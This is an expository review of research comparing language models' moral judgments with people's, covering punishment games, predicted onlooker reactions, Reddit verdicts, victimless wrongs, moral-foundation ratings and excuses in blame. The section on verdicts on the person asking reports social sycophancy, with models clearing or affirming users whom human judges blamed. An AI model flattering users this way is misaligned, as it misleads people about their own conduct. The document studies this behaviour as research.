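| GPT-3.5 | 3.55 | 4.46 | −0.91 |
| o3-mini | 2.46 | 0.05 | 2.41 |

The remainders suggest that without the question, DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing would still be about 16 times people's and o3-mini's about 11 times, while GPT-3.5 would punish less than people. These estimates are rough because the second experiment compared the models with only 76 people, who played a slightly different version of the game. GPT-3.5's result is also weak evidence because the model may not have understood the game at all. It punished more often when punishing cost more, and it reported negative feelings about equal splits.

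The other two results are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that the models judge a 16:14 split to be a serious wrong. The only penalty available takes away all 16 of the divider's points for keeping one more than half. Someone who finds the split slightly unfair but the penalty excessive will accept the split. The models' choices would fit a rule that any unfairness deserves punishment, with little regard for proportion. Letting the bystander choose the size of the penalty would show whether models still punish small wrongs severely when a milder penalty is available.

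The price of punishing also complicates the comparison because, as in the dictator game, only people gave up real money, though all 10 points were worth just a tenth of a yuan. A fairer comparison would use only the rounds in which punishing was free.

A preference for inaction can't explain why the models punish more than people, because such a preference would lead them to accept the split, the passive choice, more often. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini responded more to the price of punishing than the two models that don't reason, but they still punished much more often than people.

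Models do respond to severity in other settings. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which used crimes such as fraud and burglary, every model was more likely to report the offender for more serious crimes. We would expect the same of people, but without human answers to the same cases, we can't tell whether the models were too quick to report the minor crimes.

### Predicting how onlookers react

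A model can judge an act mildly and still expect it to outrage others. Rai and colleagues therefore also asked how people who learned of each violation would feel and what they would do, depending on whether they were family or close friends of the person responsible, acquaintances, or strangers.

People expected a good deal of restraint, especially from strangers:

| Onlooker | Would do nothing | Would confront the person |
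|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models overestimated how often onlookers would gossip or confront the person verbally, and the open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. GPT-OSS and the three closed models did shift towards predicting inaction for strangers. When asked what onlookers should do, the models shifted from gossip to direct confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

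The models also predicted harsher emotions. Open models overestimated onlookers' anger by up to 27% and their disgust by up to 16%, and closed models overestimated the contempt of acquaintances and strangers by up to 18%. Two of the closed models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated the acts about as wrong as people did, so a model can predict harsh reactions without judging the acts harshly itself. Several models predicted that onlookers would almost certainly impose some sanction once their feelings reached a moderate strength, whereas in people's answers the probability rose gradually. The models' abrupt rise resembles the jump at 16:14 in the punishment game.

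Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. When models had to say whether strangers would react, Claude predicted 73% of the reactions that people expected, and people expected 80% of the reactions that Claude predicted. Claude therefore predicted about 9% fewer reactions than people did (73/80 ≈ 0.91). For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 96% and 69%, so it predicted about 39% more.

The human baseline here is how participants expected others to react, not how people were observed to react. Rai and colleagues note that people also tend to overestimate how strictly others enforce norms. If their participants did so, real onlookers would be milder than the baseline, and the models' predictions would be even further from how people actually react. Anyone who asks one of these models how friends would react to a small lapse may get a needlessly frightening answer.

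### Verdicts on the person asking

The evidence for leniency comes from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum from which Cheung and colleagues took their everyday quarrels. Other users reply to each post with a verdict on the person who wrote it, and the reply with the most net votes determines the official verdict. Most posts are about everyday matters, but nobody has rated how serious each one is.

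In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 of these posts. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. The table shows the two main verdicts.

| Judge | Only the narrator is at fault | Only the other person is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 17% | 76.4% |
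| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3% | 88.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 55.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 1% |

PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku blamed the narrator about half as often as Redditors did, and GPT-3.5 did so nearly twice as often. Mistral blamed both sides in 35.5% of the posts and Gemma in 24.4%, compared with only about 2% for Redditors. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79.2% of the posts, but its verdicts varied a lot when it judged the same post again, so that rate is probably weak evidence of its moral standards.

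A model can be lenient because it misses what is at stake. In one post, the narrator's sister, who has social anxiety, was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for an emergency contraceptive pill, and the narrator refused to buy it for her. The winning reply condemned the narrator because the sister risked an unwanted pregnancy. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the narrator. Their answers treated the refusal as an ordinary lesson in overcoming anxiety and didn't address why this purchase mattered more than most.

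Other researchers describe leniency towards the narrator as a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called ELEPHANT to measure it. (This is a different group from Cheung and colleagues.) In one example, a user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. Redditors blamed the user, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

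The benchmark includes 2,000 posts in which Redditors blamed the narrator and 2,000 in which they didn't. In one test, models could reply only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault. The last column below is the share of narrators the model blamed minus the share Redditors blamed, in percentage points, which equals half the difference between the two error rates. A negative number means the model blamed fewer narrators.

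| Model | Cleared narrators whom Redditors blamed | Blamed narrators whom Redditors cleared | Overall departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | −23.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% | −22 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% | 13% | −21.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 14% | −15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 44% | +3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | +14.5 |

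On average, the models cleared 44% of the narrators whom Redditors blamed. A model that guessed at random would clear 50%, so to judge leniency we also need to know how often the models blamed narrators whom Redditors cleared. Taking both error rates into account, five models were clearly lenient, two were roughly neutral and Gemini was harsh. When the models replied freely, only Gemini leaned towards blame. Cheng and colleagues counted a free reply as blaming the narrator if it acknowledged any wrongdoing, so they may have understated the models' leniency.

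The direction also depends on the mix of posts. On the forum itself, the narrator is at fault in only about 18% of the posts that receive one of the two main verdicts. With that mix, a model would blame

0.18 × (1 − share of guilty narrators cleared) + 0.82 × (share of innocent narrators blamed),

where Redditors decide who is guilty. For the average model in the table this comes to about 31%, so the same models that look lenient on the balanced set would look harsh on an ordinary day's posts. Errors raise the total simply because there are many more innocent narrators to blame by mistake. GPT-3.5's 31.3% may therefore be partly due to confusing the two verdicts. The low rates of PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku can't be, since confusion would have raised them. The formula gives about 13% for GPT-4o, close to what Sachdeva and van Nuenen found for GPT-4.

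*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a later paper from the same group as ELEPHANT, covers eleven models. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and sided with 51% of the posters whom Redditors hadn't cleared. The 51% figure has the same weakness as the 44% figure, but the 49% figure compares models directly with people and suggests that models are more lenient.

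Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used newer models and told each of 1,000 conflicts twice, once by the person whom Redditors had cleared and once by the other person. A model that clears both narrators has been more lenient than Redditors towards one of them. Each model answered through the interface that developers use (the API) and through its public chat website:

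| Model | Cleared both sides, developer interface | Cleared both sides, website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

A model that answered by coin toss would clear both sides 25% of the time. Three of the models cleared both sides less often than that through the developer interface, but only Gemini did on its website. Most experiments use the developer interface, so they may underestimate how lenient ChatGPT and Claude are on their websites and overestimate how lenient DeepSeek is. To tell whether a model is lenient or harsh overall, we would also need to know how often it blamed both sides. Clearing both sides isn't always a contradiction. If the only choices are "at fault" and "not at fault", someone who thinks neither person did much wrong has to clear both.

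Klem and Peters also had GPT-4o check replies for subtler kinds of sycophancy, but its labels often differed from those of human raters. It labeled 53% of a sample of replies as accepting the narrator's framing of the conflict, while two people put the share at 31% and 36%. The verdicts on paired stories are better evidence because they don't depend on an automated judge.

Leniency towards narrators is compatible with harshness in the other experiments. In vignettes and punishment games, models judge a stranger's behaviour, while these posts come from the person being judged, who usually gives their own side of the story. To test whether this explains the difference, researchers could present the same minor wrong, with identical details, as a user's own act and as a stranger's, and have both models and people judge each version.

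## How do models judge wrongs that harm no one?

A victimless wrong is an act that people condemn, sometimes strongly, although it doesn't seem to harm anyone. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues wrote the classic examples for a 1993 study. In one of its five stories, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it because they have heard that dog meat is delicious. In Haidt's best-known story, a brother and sister have sex. They both want to, they use contraceptives and keep it secret, and they enjoy it.

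The 1993 study compared groups in the United States and Brazil. People whose morality centred on individual rights and harm were unlikely to call the acts wrong, unlike those who gave more weight to community or religious purity. In the sibling case, Haidt focused more on people's reasons. If someone said the siblings might have deformed children, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraceptives. Eventually people ran out of reasons, which Haidt took as evidence that their verdict came from intuition rather than reasoning about harm.

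### Do people see these acts as harmless?

Readers may not believe the stories' claim that nobody gets hurt. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) argue that people who condemn supposedly harmless acts see harm in them. They cite correlations above 0.86 between people's ratings of how impure an act is and how harmful it is. Gray and Pratt go as far as saying, in a 2025 review quoted on the blog Exploring the Problem Space, that "harmless wrongs do not exist".

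Ratings can be highly correlated and still differ on average, though. In an experiment in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, people saw harm in purity violations, but less than in harm violations. They gave purity violations an average of 4.14 for harmfulness, against 5.09 for harm violations.

The direction of causation is also unclear. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, which sets out the view behind Gray's argument, predicts that seeing harm in an act makes people judge it immoral, and that judging an act immoral makes them see harm in it. If the second effect is strong, people could condemn the siblings out of disgust and only then decide that somebody must be suffering. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) criticised Gray's earlier claim that harm is the essence of morality, partly because "essence" doesn't name any particular psychological process.

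If people condemn the siblings because they expect the family to suffer eventually, a model that accepts the story's happy ending could be more lenient than people even if it applied the same moral standards. To test this, researchers would need to ask both models and people to rate how harmful each act is, as well as how wrong. None of the studies below collected both ratings.

### A direct test on Haidt's stories

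A limited search found only one test of models on Haidt's stories, and it is old. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) studied Delphi, a system released by AllenAI in 2021 and trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. Delphi labels an act as good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the person.

Fraser and colleagues first gave Delphi adapted versions of standard morality questionnaires. Its answers ranked individual rights above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. People who answer this way tend to excuse the acts in the five taboo stories, so the researchers expected Delphi to do the same, but it labelled all five as wrong.

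Delphi judged merely odd behaviour just as severely. In one of sixteen descriptions, a man puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People rated the wrongness of these acts at 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi labelled eleven of them wrong and none discretionary.

Delphi condemned these harmless acts more harshly than people do, but I wouldn't generalise from that. It could not call an act slightly wrong, so we can't compare the strength of its verdicts with people's. As Fraser and colleagues point out, it also seemed unable to tell moral questions from matters of taste, and someone thinking about food might naturally call ketchup on a Caesar salad "wrong". Delphi was also a specialised classifier, unlike the general assistants that people consult now. Without it, there is very little evidence that models are harsher than people about victimless wrongs, and newer models'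 ratings are mostly more lenient than people's.

### Ratings by moral foundation

Those ratings use a set of short descriptions called the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. They are based on moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop and which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity). Each of the 116 moral vignettes describes a violation of one foundation in a single sentence. For example:

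- **Care:** a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway.
- **Loyalty:** an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.
- **Authority:** a girl ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew.
- **Sanctity:** a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner.

Another sixteen vignettes, including the one about the salad, describe acts that break a social norm but aren't immoral. Respondents rate each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

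The sanctity vignettes are the closest to victimless wrongs, and some adapt earlier stories, such as one about eating a dead pet dog. But the set also includes urinating in a public pool, which other swimmers might object to. Many loyalty and authority violations also have no obvious victim.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Peter Kirgis gave the vignettes to 21 models from six developers. For each developer and each kind of violation, he calculated

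difference = (1/*n*) × Σ (model's rating − people's average rating),

where the sum covers all *n* ratings. This is the average signed difference for vignettes of one kind. For most models, the rating of each vignette was the average of ten answers. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning ones, Kirgis averaged the three most probable answers, weighted by their probabilities.

The table sets the direction of the models' departure beside the human figures for the same vignettes.

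| Violation | People's average rating | People who judged it wrong | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 2.81 | 88.8% | Milder |
| Fairness | 2.80 | 96.5% | Harsher |
| Care | 2.79 | 93.8% | Harsher |
| Liberty | 2.57 | 91.6% | Harsher |
| Authority | 2.34 | 89.9% | Milder |
| Loyalty | 1.99 | 82.1% | Milder |

Kirgis charts the differences but doesn't give the numbers. The largest difference is for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. For social norm violations, most models averaged about zero, and only Meta's and xAI's models were at least as harsh as people. People's average was so low that the other models had little room to be milder, but their near-zero ratings clearly differ from Delphi's judgment about ketchup.

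Most of this pattern could come from how models use the scale. A model that rated the worse acts higher than people do and the milder ones lower would seem harsh about fairness, care and liberty, which people rate above 2.5, and lenient about authority, loyalty and social norms, which people rate below that. But this doesn't explain the sanctity ratings. People rate sanctity and care violations almost identically, at 2.81 and 2.79, so stretching or shifting the scale would move both averages in the same direction, yet the models were harsher about care and milder about sanctity. The lenience about sanctity is therefore the hardest part of the pattern to explain by scale use, and it also bears most directly on victimless wrongs.

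Clifford and colleagues, who collected the human ratings, surveyed only Americans aged 18 to 40 and balanced the sample to include equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, though Kirgis describes it as nationally representative. About thirty people rated each vignette. They answered roughly a decade before the models did, and attitudes may have changed since. People also disagreed about sanctity violations, so a model that doesn't condemn one may still agree with some of them. These violations have the highest average rating, but about one person in nine didn't consider them wrong, compared with one in sixteen for care violations.

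### Comparing violations directly

Another way to avoid the rating scale is to ask which of two acts is worse. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-5.2, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They sorted the vignettes into six bands by how severe people had found them, and split care violations into physical and emotional harm, which made seven kinds of violation in all. Each model compared pairs of vignettes within a band, once in each order.

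When Wasson and colleagues averaged the choices over all bands and both orders, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking. All four put physical harm first and loyalty last, as most people had done in an earlier experiment. Sanctity came second or third, ahead of fairness and emotional harm. If people found the acts within each band equally bad, this ranking is hard to reconcile with Kirgis's results, which suggest sanctity would rank below fairness.

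However, the individual rankings behind these averages were inconsistent. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or whether there was a consistent ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Sanctity's position was the least stable, coming first in some individual rankings and last in others. Wasson and colleagues warn that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones. So we probably shouldn't read much into sanctity's high average position, but the same warning applies to Kirgis's results, which are averages over many vignettes.

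### Recognising sanctity violations in pictures

A benchmark from 2024 seems to support Kirgis, though it measures something else. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-MoralBench*, used GPT-4o to expand the 116 moral vignettes into 1,160 scenes and then turned each scene into a picture with a speech bubble. Models had three tasks:

- say whether the behaviour was wrong, with an acceptable version of each scene for comparison,
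- name the foundation it violated, or answer that it wasn't morally wrong,
- choose what the character should say from an acceptable line and an immoral one.

The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the three tasks, and random guessing would give 0.38. In a later revision of the paper that includes newer models, GPT-5 did best overall but scored only 0.64 on sanctity, compared with 0.91 on fairness and 0.83 on care. Sanctity was the lowest of the six scores for all four commercial models.

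A model can score low without being lenient. If it condemned incest because it harms the family, it would lose a point for naming care instead of sanctity. It would also lose a point for condemning an acceptable scene, such as one in which a man on a train says he will take the seat next to a woman. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B concluded in its reasoning that this was wrong because it might be objectifying, which is a small example of the harshness that the original claim predicts. But Yan and colleagues also report that models often classified loyalty, authority and sanctity violations as acceptable or as outside morality, which suggests lenience.

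### Why would models be milder about sanctity?

The models' ratings in Kirgis's study look politically liberal. In American surveys, liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. Models that rated violations of one of the last three values mildly also tended to rate violations of the other two mildly, as we would expect if political outlook explained the differences.

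Other correlations fit less well. Among 1,282 Norwegians in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), people who valued care more also tended to value fairness more (a correlation of 0.61), but both correlated only weakly with the other three foundations. Kirgis found nearly the reverse in models, whose ratings of care correlated strongly with their ratings of sanctity and authority but not with their ratings of fairness. He suggests this is because every developer tries to prevent toxic output, whatever other values its models have. Some models may also give higher ratings than others overall. The comparison is loose because the Norwegians answered a questionnaire about principles instead of rating vignettes.

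Whether a model looks liberal depends on the people it is compared with. In the same survey, Norwegians scored loyalty, authority and sanctity 5 to 7 points lower than care and fairness, on scales from 6 to 36. A model that looks liberal beside a sample that is one-third conservative might look ordinary beside Norwegians. Questionnaires about principles also don't predict verdicts on particular acts very reliably. Delphi had the liberal profile but condemned every taboo story, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments.

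Perhaps models instead learned in training that an act is wrong only if it hurts someone. This would explain why Yan and colleagues' models often attributed sanctity violations to care or fairness, and it would make models milder about loyalty and authority violations that have no clear victim. On the vignettes, it predicts almost the same thing as a liberal tilt, because violations of the foundations that liberals value less also tend to lack victims. The public pool and frozen chicken vignettes could help separate the two explanations. Harm is the better explanation if models are milder than people only about the chicken, while a liberal tilt is better if they are equally mild about both. Kirgis doesn't report ratings for individual vignettes, so we can't check.

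Training for honesty can explain the large gap for loyalty without either of these ideas. Kirgis points out that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, the employee who jokes about his company's bad year is telling the truth.

Refusal to discuss sex is the weakest explanation for the mild ratings. Many of the sanctity vignettes are sexual, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this partly accounts for their models' low scores. That is possible in their benchmark, where a refusal would count as a wrong answer, but a refusal isn't a low rating on Kirgis's scale. If Kirgis left refusals out, the sum would exclude both the model's rating and the human average for that vignette. This would make the difference negative only if the models refused the acts they would have judged most harshly compared with people. We would also expect a model that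 is cautious about sex to rate the man with the chicken more harshly than people do.

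## Do models give excuses less weight in assigning blame?

An excuse lowers the blame for an act without making the act right. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found that models gave one excuse, ignorance of a danger, more weight than people did. Ignorance lowered models' ratings of responsibility by two or three points on a seven-point scale and hardly affected people's. The evidence on intent, duress and lack of control is less clear, because it mostly shows how often models disagree with people and not in which direction.

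### From causing harm to deserving blame

Suppose a driver hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. We can ask whether the driver caused the injury, whether the driver is responsible for it (has to answer for it), how much blame the driver deserves, and what punishment should follow. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes the injury but may not be responsible for it. A driving instructor may be responsible for a learner's mistake but deserve only slight blame. A driver who looks away for a moment may deserve blame but not prison.

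The path model of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe published in 2014, describes the order in which people work through such a case. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, summarise it, and for the driver it goes roughly like this:

1. Did the driver cause the collision? If a lorry shoved the car into the cyclist, the driver gets no blame.
2. Did the driver hit the cyclist on purpose? The answer determines which question comes next.
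3. If so, for what reason? A driver who was angry with the cyclist gets full blame. A driver who obeyed an armed passenger acted under duress, which is an excuse. (A reason such as saving a life might even justify the act.)
4. If not, did the driver have a duty to prevent the collision, and the ability to do so? Drivers have a duty to watch the road, so the verdict usually depends on ability. A driver who was reading a message could have seen the cyclist and was negligent. A driver whose brakes failed had no control, and one who met an unlit cyclist on a dark bend couldn't have known.

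New information can change how much an excuse reduces blame. If the driver whose brakes failed had skipped three inspections, the collision was preventable, and the brake failure is a much weaker excuse.

### Measuring the weight of an excuse

To measure how much an excuse counts, researchers need ratings of the same act with and without it:

discount = blame without the excuse − blame with the excuse,

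difference = model's discount − people's discount.

Suppose people rate the blame at 6 out of 7 for the driver who was reading a message and at 2 for the one whose brakes failed, a discount of 4. A model that answers 7 and 5 has a discount of 2, so the difference is −2 and the model gives the excuse less weight than people do. A model that answers 7 and 3 is harsher than people about both drivers, but its discount is also 4. Being harsher and giving excuses less weight are therefore separate ways to differ from people, and we can't tell from a model's average blame rating which one it has.

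### Patients who couldn't have known

Hosseini and colleagues' study allows this calculation. They gave the scenarios to twelve models and ran seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The human answers come from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues.

Two patients need a kidney, and only one is available. They are alike except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which can damage the kidneys. Patient B has stopped and has the same prospects as Patient A. In one version, Patient B knew about the risk of kidney failure. In another, Patient B didn't know but could easily have found out, and most people in the community knew. In the last, Patient B had no easy way to find out, and most people in the community didn't know either.

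Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The third was that Patient B is at fault for not getting the kidney if it goes to Patient A because of Patient B's behaviour.

| Statement about Patient B | Models: knew | Models: could easily have found out | Models: couldn't easily have found out | People: largest gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 5.89 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
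| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 4.52 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney | 3.82 | 3.43 | 1.45 | 0.61 |

(The third column follows from the models' averages over all three versions.)

For the behaviour, the models' discount was 6.38 − 3.87 = 2.51 points. People's averages differed by at most 0.03 points, so the models' discount was at least 2.48 points larger than people's. It was at least 2.58 points larger for the kidney failure and 1.76 for fault. The fault rating of 1.45 is near the bottom of the scale, which may have limited how far it could fall.

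The models also separated innocent ignorance from negligence, as the path model does. Ignorance that Patient B could easily have avoided lowered their ratings by only about half a point. Being misled counted almost the same as having no access to the facts. It made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person, an AI agent or an unnamed third party.

People may have been so unmoved by the patient's ignorance because smoking, heavy drinking and drug abuse have other well-known dangers, so even a patient who didn't know about the risk to the kidneys had taken a foolish risk. The models seem to have treated ignorance of this danger as a good excuse anyway. Testing a habit that looks entirely harmless, such as drinking a popular herbal tea, would show whether people accept ignorance as an excuse when the patient knew of no danger at all.

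The experiment presented all the versions to each model in one conversation, which made the changes easy to detect and could have exaggerated the effect. Hosseini and colleagues therefore repeated it with every question in a separate conversation, and the models still assigned much less responsibility to patients who couldn't have known.

### Responsible, but not made to pay

In another part of the study, people and models rated responsibility on a five-point scale after reading that the kidney had gone to Patient A because of Patient B's behaviour. This time the behaviours included poor diet.

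| Patient B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney disease | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all 19 configurations, the models averaged 4.43 for the behaviour, almost exactly the human figure. They also matched people on the other two questions when they used reasoning, but gave lower ratings without it. In the seven models that Hosseini and colleagues tested both ways, turning reasoning on raised the ratings by 0.36 points for the disease and 0.56 for not getting the kidney.

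In half of these scenarios, Patient B had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis. Stopping is a mitigating fact rather than an excuse for causing the damage, since it can't undo the damage. The models gave this fact at least as much weight as people did. It lowered the models' ratings by 0.11, 0.46 and 0.89 points on the three questions, compared with 0.08, 0.33 and 0.79 for people.

The models also assigned smokers less responsibility for a disease when smoking hadn't contributed to it. In a version about hip replacement, smoking complicates recovery from surgery but doesn't cause the arthritis that makes the operation necessary. The models' average rating of responsibility for the disease was 1.75, compared with 3.77 when smoking had contributed to kidney disease. They still rated the smoker's responsibility for smoking at 4.34. There are no human ratings for the hip version.

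Models differed most from people when deciding who should get the kidney. In the scenarios that varied Patient B's knowledge, 67.6% of people chose Patient A and 3.2% chose Patient B, while most of the rest preferred to decide randomly. The models decided randomly 82.6% of the time. The judgment–consequence gap in the paper's title is that models hold the patient responsible much as people do but don't use that judgment to decide who gets treatment.

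Rating a patient as highly responsible is consistent with choosing randomly between patients. A doctor can believe that smokers are responsible for smoking and also that hospitals shouldn't ration care by merit. The models' other answers fit that view. They rated the unfairness of choosing on the basis of Patient B's behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues also examined written reasoning from five configurations. In 97% of the 279 cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose randomly, its written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the responsibility and an appeal to fairness as the reason for setting it aside. A keyword program sorted most of the responses, and it's hard to explain a random choice without mentioning fairness, so I trust the acknowledgement more than the stated reason.

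How strong the preference is depends on the model and the format:

- When each question came in a separate conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%.
- Changing the option to "flip a coin" made little difference in the models tested, but "decline to choose" was less popular, at 59.1% compared with 79.3% for "decide randomly".
- Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, which is more severe than people were. GPT-5.4 mini chose Patient B about 20% of the time.
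- Reasoning raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%, but mainly because of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini.

Ignorance mattered here too. The models chose Patient A in 24.2% of cases when Patient B had known the risk, and in 7.5% when Patient B couldn't easily have known.

This restraint is odd because, in another test, models gave up points to punish slightly unfair splits more often than people did. But the two tests used different models and different penalties. A player who kept too much loses some points, while a patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year.

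### Harm as a side effect

The older evidence on intent comes from Almeida and colleagues, whose experiments included a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In it, a company chairman approves a programme that will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the harm and only wants the money. In Knobe's original study, 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was a benefit he cared about just as little, 23% said he brought it about intentionally.

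GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always classified the harm as intentional and the benefit as unintentional. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 assigned more blame for the harm than people did, but also more praise for the benefit.

The chairman could plead that the harm was only a side effect. Most people, but not all, reject that excuse, while three of the models rejected it every time. The same models were just as unanimous about the benefit, so they seem to be giving the majority's answer every time rather than judging more severely. That would lead them to give too little weight to any excuse that most people reject and too much to any that most people accept. The chairman also knew about the harm in every version, so the story can't show how much ignorance would have helped him.

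### Intent, duress and control in newer models

Yu and colleagues tested these excuses on 32 models. Some of their scenarios are rewritten Reddit quarrels, and the rest adapt classic cases from research on blame. In one classic case, a car hits a cyclist during a driving test. In another, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings without knowing that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The general didn't know about the workers and the soldier was following orders, but the platoon leader has neither excuse for choosing that building.

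For each person, the model rates responsibility and blame separately as none, low, medium or high. The benchmark also records whether the person:

- acted deliberately,
- acted freely,
- knew or should have foreseen the outcome,
- was able to prevent it,
- had a duty to prevent it.

"Deliberately" refers to the action and not the harm. A driver who runs a red light on purpose and hits a cyclist by accident has acted deliberately in this sense.

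Two psychology experts rated everybody independently, without seeing these labels. Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed and dropped the other 1,161. The standard is therefore the shared view of two specialists on fairly clear cases, and it could differ from ordinary people's average answer.

On average, the models matched the experts' exact rating 43.1% of the time for responsibility and 39.8% for blame. Grok 4.3 did best on blame, at 60.0%. Models were somewhat better at ranking the people in a scenario by blame than by responsibility, and they often identified who was more to blame but gave the wrong rating. Telling them to consider the five factors before answering raised accuracy across both tasks only from 40.5% to 41.9%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 43.1%.

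Accuracy on blame depended on which excuse was available, at least in some models:

| Excuse | GPT-5 mini, without → with excuse | Grok 4.3, without → with excuse | Gemma 3 4B, without → with excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't act deliberately | 54% → 33% | 59% → 62% | 45% → 11% |
| Acted under orders or pressure | 56% → 56% | 63% → 60% | 49% → 44% |
| Couldn't have foreseen the outcome | 60% → 36% | 61% → 59% | 49% → 20% |
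| Couldn't have prevented the outcome | 55% → 37% | 61% → 58% | 45% → 18% |

GPT-5 mini matched the experts much less often when the person lacked intent, foresight or control, but duress didn't reduce its agreement with them. Gemma's rate of 11% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so its errors must have been systematic. The experts presumably assigned little blame to people who hadn't acted deliberately, in which case Gemma was probably too harsh.

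That is only an inference, because Yu and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors. The scenarios with and without an excuse also differ in other ways, so these gaps aren't discounts in the sense defined above. For each excuse, Grok was about equally accurate with and without it, which suggests that any neglect of excuses isn't common to all models.

All of the scenarios end badly, so they can't test whether luck affects blame either. If two drivers read messages at the same junction and only one hits a cyclist, people may blame that driver more, though both were equally careless. Testing whether models do the same would require a matching scenario in which nobody gets hurt.

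### Do excuses register inside the model?

Yu and colleagues also investigated whether models keep track of the five factors internally. They took the list of numbers **h** that a model computes just before it gives its rating and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each factor. The probe's estimate that the factor is present is

1 / (1 + e^(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))),

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. For deliberate action and duty, the probes were right nearly 90% of the time in three of the five small models they examined, compared with 50% for guessing.

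A probe can detect information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore changed **h** in the direction that the probe associates with a factor and checked whether the rating moved as theories of blame predict. More deliberateness, for example, should increase blame. Deliberateness and duty passed this test in all five models at two of the later layers. The ability to prevent the outcome passed least often.

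So these models take some account of whether somebody acted deliberately. But the test shows only that this factor can move ratings in the right direction, not that the models give it the right weight. Llama 3.2 1B also passed for deliberate action and duty, yet its ranking of people by blame had almost no correlation with the experts' ranking (0.009).

### Sympathy in court

Legal cases might be different, because courts decide which excuses count. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that had already been used in an experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, and prompts meant to make it decide more like the judges had little success. Students who took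 part in the same experiment responded similarly to GPT-4o, so this isn't simply a difference between people and models.

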